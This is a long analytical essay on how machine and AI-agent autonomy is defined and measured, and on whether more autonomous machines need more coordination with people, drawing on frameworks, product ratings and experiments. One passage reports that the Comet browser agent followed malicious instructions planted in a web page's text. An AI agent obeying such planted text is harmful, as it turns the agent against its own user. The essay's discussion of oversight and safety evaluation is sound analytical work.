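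Control and freedom do compete over any single decision, as Shneiderman's example of pain relief after surgery shows. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, so it is low on both axes. A more automated pump chooses doses based on the time of day and body sensors. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, but typically locks for 6 to 10 minutes after each one and limits the total over a few hours. In the design Shneiderman favors, the patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses the dose and prevents an overdose, and staff in a control center monitor hundreds of pumps.

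That last pump is high on both axes because the patient decides when to ask for a dose and the software decides how much to give. Only one of them can have the final say on the size of a dose, but most work contains many decisions, and designers can give these to different parties, so high control and high automation are compatible. It is hard to say how much control the patient has overall, and Shneiderman names objective measures of control and autonomy as a task for future research.

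The IHMC pair also doesn't show who holds the control that a machine lacks, because self-directedness lumps all outside control together. The patient can't control the fixed drip, for example, but the drip has no freedom either, because a nurse set the rate. Shneiderman's vertical axis runs opposite to self-directedness and mainly measures the user's control.

His horizontal axis is closest to self-sufficiency, but it measures how much of the work a machine does, not how well it does it. He puts the self-driving cars of 2020 high on automation and cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, as a case of excessive automation. Its designers believed their flight-control software could not fail, left it out of the pilots' manual, and did not train pilots to override it. Bradshaw and colleagues would call that over-trust, made worse by opacity.

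Shneiderman denies that computers are teammates or "co-active partners", a phrase he aims at Johnson and colleagues, and wants designers to make human responsibility clear. The two sides differ less in practice than in wording, since his own pump refuses some of its patient's requests, which most tools don't do. But a substantive disagreement remains, because the IHMC group expects a machine's freedom to grow with its ability, while Shneiderman would keep human control high in complex, poorly understood work and reduce it only as the work becomes predictable.

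### Autonomous from whom?

*From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003), by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of Italy's National Research Council, treats autonomy as a relation with three terms: an agent is autonomous *about* something *with respect to* someone. This definition accounts for the different relations that a patient and a nurse have to the same drip. Similarly, the soda robot may be autonomous about its route with respect to its owner, but not about its power supply with respect to the neighbor whose charger it borrows. Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish executive autonomy, the freedom to choose means, from goal autonomy.

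The IHMC group's 2004 chapter offers a rough comparison between its own terms and three kinds of autonomy that Falcone and Castelfranchi describe:

- Environmental autonomy is independence from the stimuli around the agent. The chapter relates it to the range of possible actions, on the ground that an agent whose surroundings wholly determine its behavior has few actions open to it.
- Social autonomy is independence from other agents. Its self-sufficiency aspect corresponds to the difference between what an agent can achieve alone and what it can achieve with others.
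- Deontic autonomy (from the Greek for duty) corresponds to the permissions and obligations that govern the agent's choices.

The social and deontic comparisons work well and line up with self-sufficiency and self-directedness, but the environmental one does not. A moth near a lamp could fly in any direction, so many actions are possible for it in the chapter's sense, but the lamp largely determines which one it takes. The moth is able to fly elsewhere and nobody forbids it to, but it lacks independence from its surroundings, which is not a separate dimension in the IHMC pair.

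### Range and reliability

Earlier it proved hard to fit reliability into the IHMC definition of self-sufficiency, which sets no threshold for doing a job competently. Goodrich and colleagues, who equate autonomy with the algorithms an agent can perform, supply a way to do it. They imagine every path that events could take once the robot starts work, from any starting situation and within a time limit. All the paths that the robot's algorithm can produce make up its *behavior potential*. Those that reach the goal make up its *success potential*. Dividing one by the other gives what they call fulfillment:

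Fulfillment = size of success potential ÷ size of behavior potential

A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner cools the room from any starting temperature without help, so its fulfillment is 1, but it can produce very few kinds of behavior. A single grade for self-sufficiency would not show both facts.

Goodrich and colleagues also computed fulfillment for a simulated robot crossing a 17-by-17 grid with narrow passages between walls. When the robot moved in its intended direction only 40 percent of the time and had 40 steps, it reached the far corner in none of 50 runs. When it moved as intended 90 percent of the time, had 60 steps and followed a plan that gave more weight to distant rewards, it succeeded in all 50. The ratio thus measures how self-sufficiency changes with the situation.

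Their definition of levels works less well. One robot has a higher level of autonomy than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other succeeds, and in some others too. In a further test of three plans over 50 trials, the worst plan reached the goal twice, but one of those successes came in a trial where the best plan failed, so by this definition the best plan did not have a higher level than the worst. Because a single lucky run can prevent a ranking, hardly any two robots would be comparable in a world with much chance in it, a problem that counting successes avoids.

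All of these quantities concern ability. Goodrich and colleagues discuss self-directedness, but they treat it as another ability. An agent that selects its own goals must have an algorithm for doing so, and one can ask how often that algorithm succeeds. This covers how an agent forms goals but leaves out permission. A ban on using the elevator would reduce the care-home robot's success potential just as a lack of skill would.

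Goodrich and colleagues add two things to the IHMC pair: reliability and the effect of helping a robot on the person who helps. A person who guides a robot raises its success potential but has less attention for her own work, so her own success potential falls. The nurse who holds the fire door lets the robot finish more jobs, but for that minute she is not with a resident. Goodrich and colleagues sketch a case in which a robot that asks before acting succeeds most often, but the team as a whole does better with one that acts and then reports, because it takes less of the person's time. The sketch, which is a diagram and not a measurement, shows that the best arrangement for a machine need not be the best for the people around it.

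### The user's role as a scale

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) returns to a single scale, based on the user's role in the work. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To hold ability constant, the paper describes one agent at each of five levels, with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

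| Level | User's role | What happens with the report |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and completes code on demand |
| L2 | Collaborator | They share out the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks for advice; the user comments but may be unable to take over |
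| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs a password, say, or a sign-off on the format |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can separate from capability. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day, while a far more able one consults its user at every step. This is right about self-directedness, and the IHMC group drew the same distinction. But capability limits how much autonomy an agent can handle. A strong agent held at L1 is still useful, whereas a weak agent at L5 will fail with nobody watching unless its task is easy.

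They care about the separation because it affects how AI systems are tested for safety. Some AI companies' safety policies treat it as a warning sign if a model can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own revenue. Suppose an L5 agent can do this alone, while an L4 agent needs its user to click "approve" once. A test of unaided success would count only the L5 agent as dangerous, though the two pose nearly the same risks.

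The five levels mostly measure self-directedness, and they divide it more finely than the IHMC pair does, since they distinguish users who can take over the work from users who can only send comments. But users get involved to give help as well as permission, so the levels also partly measure self-sufficiency. For example, an L4 agent that stops for a password lacks a resource, which Johnson and colleagues count as part of capacity.

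Feng and colleagues propose a test, called assisted evaluation, that makes the two reasons harder to separate. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches a required success rate, it is an L5 agent. Otherwise, a user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting, then giving advice, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches that rate.

This test finds the least help an agent needs, which is close to self-sufficiency. An agent designed to seek advice, but to carry on when nobody replies, could pass alone and be rated L5, although its design puts it at L3. Another might be rated L4 only because its developers made it wait for approval. Kolluri and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by counting human approvals under rules fixed before the agent starts. The difference matters because Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to certify the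 highest level at which an agent may operate, and a certificate about permission should not rest on a test of ability.

### Autonomy as one property among four

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe an agent by four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment. Goal complexity concerns how far an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle. They graded four systems:

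| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade for autonomy, but their grades in the other columns show how much that grade leaves out. Efficacy is the most useful addition because it partly supplies the axis for harm that the IHMC plane lacks. It combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, real but reached only through people, or physical. An agent with a minor effect on the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with complete control of a simulation. Goal complexity and generality mostly divide self-sufficiency more finely, although the top grade for goal complexity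 also includes an agent generating its own goals.

The autonomy scale itself is less careful. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted it from the SAE levels for cars, and every grade above zero contains two statements, which the table below pulls apart. (The "principal" is the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts.)

| Grade | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single task | Directly oversees everything else |
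| 2 | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over |
| 3 | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the work when those circumstances don't hold |
| 5 | All tasks | Nothing |

The middle column is self-sufficiency and the right-hand column is self-directedness. The scale works only for systems that increase in both together, along the IHMC diagonal. An agent that can do every task but whose owner requires approval for the critical steps belongs at 5 for self-sufficiency and at 3 for self-directedness.

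Mixing the two dimensions also causes a problem in their conclusions about regulation. They write that agents can reach higher levels of autonomy only through less frequent and weaker oversight, but they also recommend stronger oversight for more autonomous agents, including continuous monitoring for those at grade 4. Taken literally, the stronger oversight would lower the grade that triggered it. Both statements make sense once the two dimensions are separated, because more oversight reduces an agent's freedom, and a more able agent may need more oversight.

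### Thirty products rated by the user's role

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the user-role levels to products on the market at the end of 2025. They documented 30 widely used agents: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. Each product had to reach at least grade 3 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which they treat as corresponding to L2. The match is not exact, because grade 3 describes how many tasks a system can do and L2 describes how a user and an agent share the planning.

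The ratings differed by type of product. Chat assistants mostly worked at L1 to L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents ran at L4 to L5 and gave users little opportunity to intervene during a task. On business platforms, the level depended on whether the agent was being built or running. Users build an agent at L1 or L2, choosing its triggers and limits by hand, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, set off by an incoming email or a database change with nobody involved.

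Single products spanned almost the whole scale. An ordinary exchange with a chat assistant is L1, while a "deep research" request to the same assistant can run at L3 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at L1 to L3 while a customer sets them up and at L5 once automatic triggers start them. Assigning one level to a whole product would be uninformative, as the Defense Science Board complained in 2012 about assigning one level to a whole military vehicle. Staufer and colleagues also warn that users may not anticipate which of their requests will lead a chat assistant to act on the outside world.

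The Index's ratings are based on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, not on tests of how the agents behave. They therefore describe nominal rather than actual freedom. The Index lists documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that run on their own, although even L5 assumes an off switch. Those four may still have one, because documentation can leave things out. The ratings also go out of date quickly. The Index reports that command-line coding agents ask for explicit confirmation before they edit files or run commands, but this is no longer Claude Code's default on many plans.

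The Index also shows why it matters whom an agent is free from. Staufer and colleagues rate Perplexity's Comet browser at L4 to L5, the highest in the Index, because it proceeds without its user once started. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet could follow malicious instructions in a web page's text. It was largely free of its user but open to control by whoever wrote the page. This doesn't lower its level on the user-role scale, but in Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms it had little environmental autonomy.

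Ratings by user role are still unusual. Lassiter and Bent (September 2026) survey ways to evaluate agents in *Defining AI Agents* and report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent performs tasks. They give no count, and the example they cite, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, is a grading scheme, not a benchmark. So the claim is an informed impression, though METR's time horizons fit it.

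Lassiter and Bent agree with Feng and colleagues that such tests are not enough. They also describe a scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, that grades only the freedom to act. At the lowest level, a system just makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the top, it acts with no human involvement. A benchmark could show a company which of two purchasing agents finds the better price, but the company would need a scale like the OECD's to find out whether either agent will ask before spending the money.

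## The claim that more autonomous machines need more coordination with people

The IHMC group argues that more autonomous machines need more coordination with people. Coordination means fitting one party's actions to another's, for example by sharing information, agreeing on a plan or asking for help. Companies, by contrast, hope to save labor by giving machines more freedom, because a purchasing agent that spends money without asking seems to need nobody.

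### Three claims that are easy to confuse

IHMC researchers have made three different claims about coordination. One is that it stays necessary however capable machines become. Bradshaw and colleagues defend this claim in their list of seven myths, which includes the idea that full autonomy makes human-machine collaboration unnecessary. They note that human experts had crucial roles in nearly all of the most challenging deployments, such as military drones and disaster-inspection robots. The experts made up for what the machines could not do, but their job also included planning and carrying out the mission together.

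A stronger claim is that the need for coordination grows as machines improve. Johnson and Vera (2019) state it most clearly in *No AI Is an Island*, writing that "the more intelligent the technological system, the greater the need for collaborative skills". Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 forecast was an early version of this claim. They reasoned that computers would replace some human functions in remote control but place greater demands on other human functions.

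The remaining claim is that performance suffers if designers neglect coordination. Johnson and colleagues write in their 2012 article that more autonomy can eventually make a mixed team of people and machines perform worse if nobody attends to how its members depend on each other. They also predict that managing interdependence will matter more in the coming years, but their reason is that future robots will do more collaborative jobs. The 2011 article comes closer to saying that the need for coordination grows, since it predicts that sophisticated automation will mature from independence to interdependence. The 2014 paper is mainly about how to design for interdependence and does not rely on a growing need for it.

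| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Coordination stays necessary | A machine that does useful work for people without any coordination |
| The need for coordination grows | A machine that became abler while people had to coordinate with it less |
| Neglecting coordination harms performance | An abler machine whose designers ignored coordination and whose team did as well as any |

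Evidence that neglecting coordination is disastrous may not show that machines need more of it as they become more autonomous. Modern car engines run longer between oil changes than older ones did, but a driver who never changes the oil will still ruin the engine. Similarly, machines could need coordination less often as they improve, even if neglecting it were still disastrous.

Whether the need for coordination grows also depends on how we measure it. Suppose one purchasing agent handles 10 orders a day and asks its manager about five of them, while a better agent handles 1,000 and asks about 20. The manager answers four times as many questions, but the share of orders that need an answer falls from 50 percent to 2 percent. Johnson and Vera don't choose between these measures. They write about skills, which suggests they mean how well the machine must coordinate, not how often.

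### Larger jobs

The better purchasing agent creates more questions only because its owner gives it more orders. Bradshaw and colleagues expect this to happen generally. They cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement in a system to work faster or more intensively. The time a machine saves therefore goes into more work, which needs more coordination. The Predator drone, which collected so much more data that the military needed extra analysts, fits this pattern. Johnson and Vera also cite the "autonomy paradox" that Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone described in 2011, in which the US Defense Department's investments in autonomy raised its operating costs when they were supposed to lower them.

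The law describes what organizations choose to do with a better machine, and they can choose otherwise. If a military flew the same number of missions with more capable drones, it might well need fewer people. Some jobs also have a limited amount of work to do. For example, a family that buys a better robot vacuum cleaner still has the same floors to clean.

The argument is stronger if we consider the importance of the work instead of its quantity. A company that lets an agent order stationery may later let it negotiate leases. One question about a ten-year lease deserves more thought than 20 questions about stationery, and the manager needs more information to answer it. So even if more capable machines ask fewer questions, their questions may be harder.

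### The substitution myth

Automating part of a job changes the rest of it, which is another reason to expect more coordination. The substitution myth is the belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave everything else as it was. Bradshaw and colleagues cite Christoffersen and Woods (2002), *How to make automated systems team players*, for this point. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of writing an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil, which speeds up some parts of the work but requires different skills and can't be done in a power cut. Similarly, someone whose robot does a household chore has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it.

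The way designers traditionally divide work makes the myth tempting. Johnson and colleagues (2014) repeat an observation by the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon that there would be no coordination problems if organizing only meant assigning tasks. If a list assigns the cooking to one person and the serving to another, the server still has to find out when the food will be ready.

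The guide dog example in the same paper shows how a solution creates new dependencies, since the owner then has to control where the dog goes. Johnson and colleagues call this effect cascading, because meeting the new need may create another. For example, the dog has to learn commands, and its owner has to give them consistently.

The guide dog example shows that help brings new dependencies, but not that they outweigh the old ones. Somebody who owns a dishwasher has to load it, empty it and buy salt for it, but these new tasks take less time than washing dishes by hand. To show that automation increases coordination overall, one would have to compare the coordination it creates with the coordination it removes.

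### Help that a self-sufficient machine can still use

Some dependencies do disappear as machines improve. Johnson and colleagues give a train as an example of hard interdependence, the kind that the work requires. The engine provides power and the cargo car provides space, so neither can move the cargo alone. If a machine gains a capacity it lacked, it no longer has a hard dependence on others for that capacity.

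Soft interdependence, in which help is optional but makes the work go better, can remain after a machine no longer needs help. Johnson and colleagues propose a table for finding both kinds of interdependence. For each task, designers use colors to rate how well one party can do it alone and how much a teammate could help. A robot that sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug becomes more reliable with a person's help. A person who can easily walk to a room may still get there sooner if a robot works out the shortest route. A care-home robot that never fails to deliver the mail could skip a trip if a nurse told it that a resident was away.

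But if the help is optional, it's hard to see why coordination is *necessary*. Soft interdependence shows only that coordination may remain useful, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the time and effort it takes. A nurse who keeps the robot informed of every resident's movements has less time for the residents. Johnson and colleagues partly accept this, warning that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

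The benefit of coordination is also easy to underestimate because much of it comes on rare occasions. A copilot who checks the pilot's course adds nothing measurable to a flight unless the pilot makes a mistake. A company that measured its machines only on ordinary days would therefore conclude that they needed less human attention than they do.

### Observability, predictability and directability

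Johnson and colleagues name three properties that parties need to manage their interdependence. Each applies in both directions, so a person and a robot may each need to follow what the other is doing.

- Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of a party's state and of what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that others can foresee a party's actions well enough to rely on them when planning their own.
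- Directability means that others can influence what a party does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

They apply these properties to a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one. When uncertain, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld device, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. The person had to be able to see the obstacle (observability) and count on the robot to ask before it went on (predictability). The answer also had to change where the robot went (directability). The designer aims to provide enough of each property for the particular kind of help, and more is not always better.

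Christoffersen and Woods earlier listed only two basic requirements, observability and directability. Their observability included seeing what a machine would do next, which Johnson and colleagues treat separately as predictability. The separation is useful because a machine can have one without the other. For example, an app may show where a robot lawnmower is but not when it will finish.

A report from the US National Academies has a similar list: teammates should be able to predict each other, redirect each other and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the report's discussion follows a 2004 paper by Gary Klein and others, including Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich of IHMC.

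### Are abler machines harder to follow?

If people must observe and predict a machine, coordination gets harder as its behavior becomes more difficult to understand. Operators who give every command know what the machine is doing, but when one command starts an hour of work, they lose track unless the machine reports its actions. In the 2012 experiment with colored blocks, players reported less awareness of the agent's actions as it did more alone. Johnson and Vera note that pilots typically need longer training to qualify on more advanced airliners.

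Their other example partly undercuts the claim. The original Roomba bumped around a room at random. The later 980 model builds a map, returns to its charger when the battery runs low and resumes where it left off. Its app shows which areas it has cleaned, how long the job will take and when it has finished, and lets the owner schedule the cleaning. Johnson and Vera take this as evidence that a maturing technology always comes to need teamwork. But the robot could report its progress in such detail only because it had become more capable. The new Roomba is easier to monitor than the old one, and an owner who never opens the app still gets clean floors.

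A more serious difficulty arises when a person must be ready to take over. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, calls it the automation conundrum. As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to be "aware of critical information and able to take over manual control when needed". Endsley explains that people are poor at watching for rare events, trust a machine that has been working well, and may get less feedback than when they did the job themselves. They also take in information less well when they observe passively than when they take part. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice and to work out what is happening.

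Endsley's figures for self-driving cars tested in California show how rarely a driver may need to act. In 2017, Waymo's cars averaged 5,596 miles between disengagements, when the automated driving stopped and a human driver had to take control. Delphi's averaged 22.4 miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a Delphi test driver would have had to act about every 45 minutes, and a Waymo driver about once in 187 hours, or more than four working weeks. Waymo's automation was better, which made it harder for its drivers to stay alert.

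In a hypothetical example, a car makes a dangerous error on one trip in 100, and its driver catches nine errors in ten. Over 100,000 trips, the car makes 1,000 errors and the driver misses 100. Engineers then make the car ten times more reliable, so it makes only 100 errors, but the driver has become less attentive and catches only three in ten, missing 70. Uncaught errors fall by only 30 percent, and they would not have fallen at all if the driver had stopped paying attention completely.

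But this difficulty eventually shrinks as the car becomes more reliable. If the car made one error in 100,000 trips, at most one error would go uncaught, even if the driver paid no attention. Endsley accepts that cars could operate without a human driver once they were safer than people. The need for a watchful person is therefore greatest at intermediate reliability, when a machine is reliable enough that its overseer's attention drifts but not reliable enough to run without one. The automation conundrum supports the claim that coordination needs grow with autonomy for machines approaching this range, but contradicts it for machines that have passed it.

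Johnson and Vera's 2019 comparison of two car companies has aged badly for this reason. They argued that Tesla, which had kept the driver involved, had been selling cars for years, while Waymo, which had tried to eliminate the driver, still had no commercial product. Waymo has since carried paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. It avoided the problem of inattentive drivers by making a car that does not need a driver, at least in the areas where it operates.

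### Who answers for the result

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that however reliable a machine becomes, only people are held responsible for what it does, and only people decide how much authority to give it. They call the people responsible "problem holders". Because problem holders have to answer for the machine's mistakes, they have reason to stay informed and to make sure they can intervene.

This is a good argument that some human involvement will last, since it does not depend on any weakness in the machine. But that involvement may not have to be coordination during the work. A company that makes car brakes may be liable if they fail, but it has nobody present when a driver uses them. It meets its responsibility beforehand, through design and testing, and afterward, through repairs and compensation. The owner of an AI agent could do much the same by limiting what the agent may spend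 and reviewing its records each week.

Responsibility also doesn't automatically grow with ability. The owner of a very able agent that only orders stationery has little to answer for. Responsibility grows when people give the agent more consequential work, so this argument must be combined with the one about larger jobs to support the claim that more autonomous machines need more coordination with people.

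### From dividing autonomy to managing interdependence

In 2011, Johnson and colleagues made interdependence, rather than autonomy, the starting point for design. In 2019, Johnson and Vera treated levels of automation as a small part of a larger scheme, listing them among the ways of organizing a team, alongside the team's knowledge of the situation, its skills and its strategy for using them.

In the early 2020s, IHMC researchers went further and treated the word "autonomy" itself as misleading, because it encourages engineers to pursue a perfectly independent machine. In their account, people and machines that share a goal form a rough plan, which includes some things that one party can do alone and some that need both. Work may be shared out of necessity, as when a table is too heavy for one person, or by choice, as when a manager assigns two people to an easy job so that one can learn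 from the other. Dividing a job by levels of autonomy settles who does the separate parts, but it gives designers little help with the shared ones.

Cohen, Grosz and colleagues responded to Johnson and Vera in a 2019 letter, *The Case for Teamwork*. They pointed out that they and many others had been arguing for teamwork for three decades and had built theories and computer models of it. Johnson and Vera replied that they did not claim the idea was new. They wanted to reach engineers outside the field, whose products still showed little sign of this research.

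A more important problem is that making interdependence central could make the claim about coordination true by definition. People build machines for human purposes, so every machine depends on people in some way, if only to switch it on. If that counts as coordination, no machine could be a counterexample to the claim. The later IHMC work guards against this by distinguishing teamwork from looser kinds of interdependence. Two musicians playing a duet are a team because they depend on each other and intend to achieve something together. Drivers on a busy road also depend on each other, but they have separate destinations and mostly just follow the traffic rules. A machine might need to fit in with people only in the way that drivers fit in with each other.

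### Distant probes and factories

Bradshaw and colleagues accept that some machines, including some in factories, should work with as little human involvement as possible. NASA's Remote Agent software was meant to direct spacecraft so far from Earth that instructions would arrive too late to deal with an urgent problem or an unexpected scientific opportunity.

Johnson and colleagues' table allows for similar exceptions on a smaller scale, since one of its colors marks tasks that a teammate cannot help with. In a 2013 contest with simulated robots, signals between operator and robot took at least half a second. The IHMC team concluded that an operator could do little to help the robot balance as it walked, so they concentrated on making its walking software reliable.

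In each of these cases, either help would arrive too late or the work is predictable enough not to need it. People still coordinate with a probe, but mostly before and after the events. Engineers decide what it should look for, and scientists later interpret the data it sends back.

### The elevator

Elevators used to have operators, who drove the car with a lever, stopped it level with the floor and opened the doors. Automatic controls took over these tasks, and the operators' jobs almost disappeared. The elevator became far more autonomous, yet people now do much less to coordinate with it, since a passenger just presses a button and watches the display.

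Measured in hours of human work per trip, automatic elevators need far less coordination with people than elevators with operators did, so they are a clear counterexample to the claim that the need always grows with autonomy. Some coordination now happens elsewhere, because technicians inspect the machinery, somebody answers the emergency phone and firefighters can take control. But elevators also needed inspections and repairs when they had operators.

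The elevator example does not refute the other two claims. Elevators and passengers still coordinate somewhat, though in a way that resembles following traffic rules more than playing a duet. Neglecting that coordination would do harm, since an elevator with no floor display or alarm button would serve its passengers badly. Elevators could do without an operator partly because they move along a fixed shaft between a few fixed stops.

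### Ten thousand agents and a proof

An elevator's job is simple, so it may be a poor guide to machines that do difficult work. Mathematics is a harder test. Suppose 10,000 AI agents spend 100 hours on a famous open problem and produce a proof that a computer can check step by step.

Nobody could follow the agents' work as it happened. They would work for a million hours in total, and a person watching one agent at a time for 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to see it all. The team would be extremely opaque by the standards of observability and predictability. But the proof would be no less reliable, because the computer would check every step. Mathematicians don't need to know how the agents found the proof to know that it is correct.

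Much of the coordination that a human team needs would either disappear or take place among the agents. People would still have to coordinate with the machines at the beginning, to choose the problem and state it exactly, and at the end, to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians care about. A proof checker accepts a correct proof even if it proves the wrong statement. For example, if the agents had proved the result only under an extra assumption, a reader who overlooked the assumption would think they had proved more than they did.

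The checker also couldn't settle questions of responsibility. If a mathematician complained that the agents had used her unpublished method, people would have to decide who deserved credit, which might be easier if they could trace how the agents arrived at their approach.

With elevators and computer-checked proofs, people can state the goal exactly in advance, and checking the result takes far less work than producing it. A passenger can see at a glance whether the car has reached the ninth floor, and a computer can check a proof that people could not have found. When both conditions hold, a machine can become much more capable while people coordinate with it less. Other work lacks one or both conditions. Nobody can state exactly what it means for a care-home resident to be well looked after, and the only way to tell whether she is may be to spend time with her. The purchasing agent falls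 somewhere in between. Its manager can check in seconds what price it paid, but she may have to repeat much of its research to judge whether it chose a reliable supplier.

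## What experiments and field studies show about autonomy and coordination

Elevators and computer-checked proofs show that people can coordinate less with a machine as it improves, but two examples cannot show how often that happens. Researchers have observed teams of people and machines in simulators and the field. Their results bear on three separate claims: that coordination stays necessary, that the need for it grows with autonomy, and that neglecting it harms performance.

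### The colored blocks

Johnson and colleagues designed their 2012 experiment to test the claim about neglect. They expected an agent that did more alone to be less of a burden but more opaque. They predicted that at some point the opacity would hurt the team more than the lighter burden helped, so the team with the most autonomous agent would not perform best.

Twenty-four students at Delft, aged 19 to 39, each worked with a software agent to collect colored blocks from nine rooms and drop them off in a set order. The student moved one figure around a map and gave orders to the agent, which moved another. Neither could see the other, or any blocks outside the room it was in. Every student played four versions of the game, which differed in the orders the agent accepted.

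| Version | Orders the student could give | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Go to a room, enter it, pick up a block | Nothing |
| Bundled steps | Go to a room and enter it, as one order | Nothing |
| Find and deliver | Find a color, deliver a color | Which room to search |
| Whole job | Achieve the goal | Which room to search, which block to fetch, and when |

The agent remembered every room it had visited and made no mistakes. It reported when it had finished an order and gave no other information.

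As the agent did more, the students gave it fewer orders and, as predicted, found it less demanding but harder to follow. All 24 ranked the versions on burden and on awareness, meaning how well they could follow and anticipate what the agent did. Johnson and colleagues tested the rankings with a chi-squared statistic, which grows as people agree more about the order. Anything above 7.8 was significant, and identical rankings from every student would have given 72. The statistic was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness, so the students agreed more about losing track of the agent than about the lighter burden.

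The evidence on performance is weaker. Average completion time was lowest in a version with less than full autonomy, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical error added perhaps 30. Johnson and colleagues add that the whole-job version was not the fastest for 83 percent of the students (20). With four versions, chance alone would produce this result for 75 percent (18), so the difference means little.

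The errors fit the prediction better. The student and the agent wasted time holding blocks of the same color almost only in the whole-job version, the only one in which the agent chose its own block. The agent also blocked the student's way into a room far more often in that version. Students lost five boxes in the whole-job version and three in the single-step version, but the total of ten in 96 games is too few to prove much. The agent stood idle less as its autonomy rose, but the teams did not finish reliably sooner.

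When asked which team performed best, 63 percent of the students chose the one with the find-and-deliver agent and 17 percent chose the one with the whole-job agent. They also preferred to play with the find-and-deliver agent again. Their reasons included "predictable" and "automatic, but still have control". One student called it the cleverest, although the whole-job agent could do more.

### What the blocks leave open

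Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out support for coordination, so no version paired high autonomy with an agent that shared its plans. We therefore can't tell whether neglecting coordination caused the damage, or whether a few messages would have made the whole-job team the best of the four.

The reporting rule makes this gap more serious. Because the agent reported only when it finished an order, larger orders meant fewer reports. A student who gave one order for the whole game would have heard back only at the end. The agent could have announced "I have the red block" without giving up any autonomy, so part of the opacity came from how the designers chose to have it report. This fits the IHMC view that neglect is the problem, but it weakens the case that autonomy itself makes a machine hard to follow.

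The agent's ability and freedom also increased together. Going from bundled steps to find-and-deliver gave it both a search routine and permission to use it, so we can't tell which of the two the students liked. Johnson and colleagues also ordered the versions partly by Sheridan and Verplank's levels, the kind of scale they reject, and partly by neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being useful. Using such a scale is fair where the order is obvious, and the whole-job agent was clearly more autonomous than the single-step one. But Johnson and colleagues admitted that the scale gave little guidance on bundled steps, where the agent made no new decisions.

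The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim about neglect. Its evidence for the claim that the need for coordination grows is mixed, because students exchanged fewer messages with a more autonomous agent but found it harder to work out what the agent was doing.

A smaller experiment suggests that how much a team coordinates may depend more on the task than on the machine. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had twelve people play the game in teams of two to eight and let them talk freely. When the required order of blocks became more complex, the players tried to coordinate more often. Typically, about 60 percent of what they said was updates on progress or on where blocks were, which the game did not strictly require. The players had not become more capable, but their work depended more on one another's, so a machine that got better at an unchanged job would not necessarily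 need to communicate more.

### Robots far away

In the field study *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) observed people working with a remote robot to learn how its autonomy affected common ground, which they defined as an accurate, shared understanding of the robot's context, planning and actions. Users reached this understanding in different ways, and it was hard to maintain when the robot was highly autonomous.

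The three parts of their definition help explain why. An operator who sends a distant robot each command may misjudge its surroundings, since she sees them only through its cameras, but she knows the plan because she made it. When the robot plans for itself, she can also be wrong about what it plans to do and why it acted as it did. Johnson and colleagues cite the study to illustrate this lack of transparency. The study supports the claim that coordination gets harder as autonomy rises, but because it only observed people using one robot, it cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of other differences between situations.

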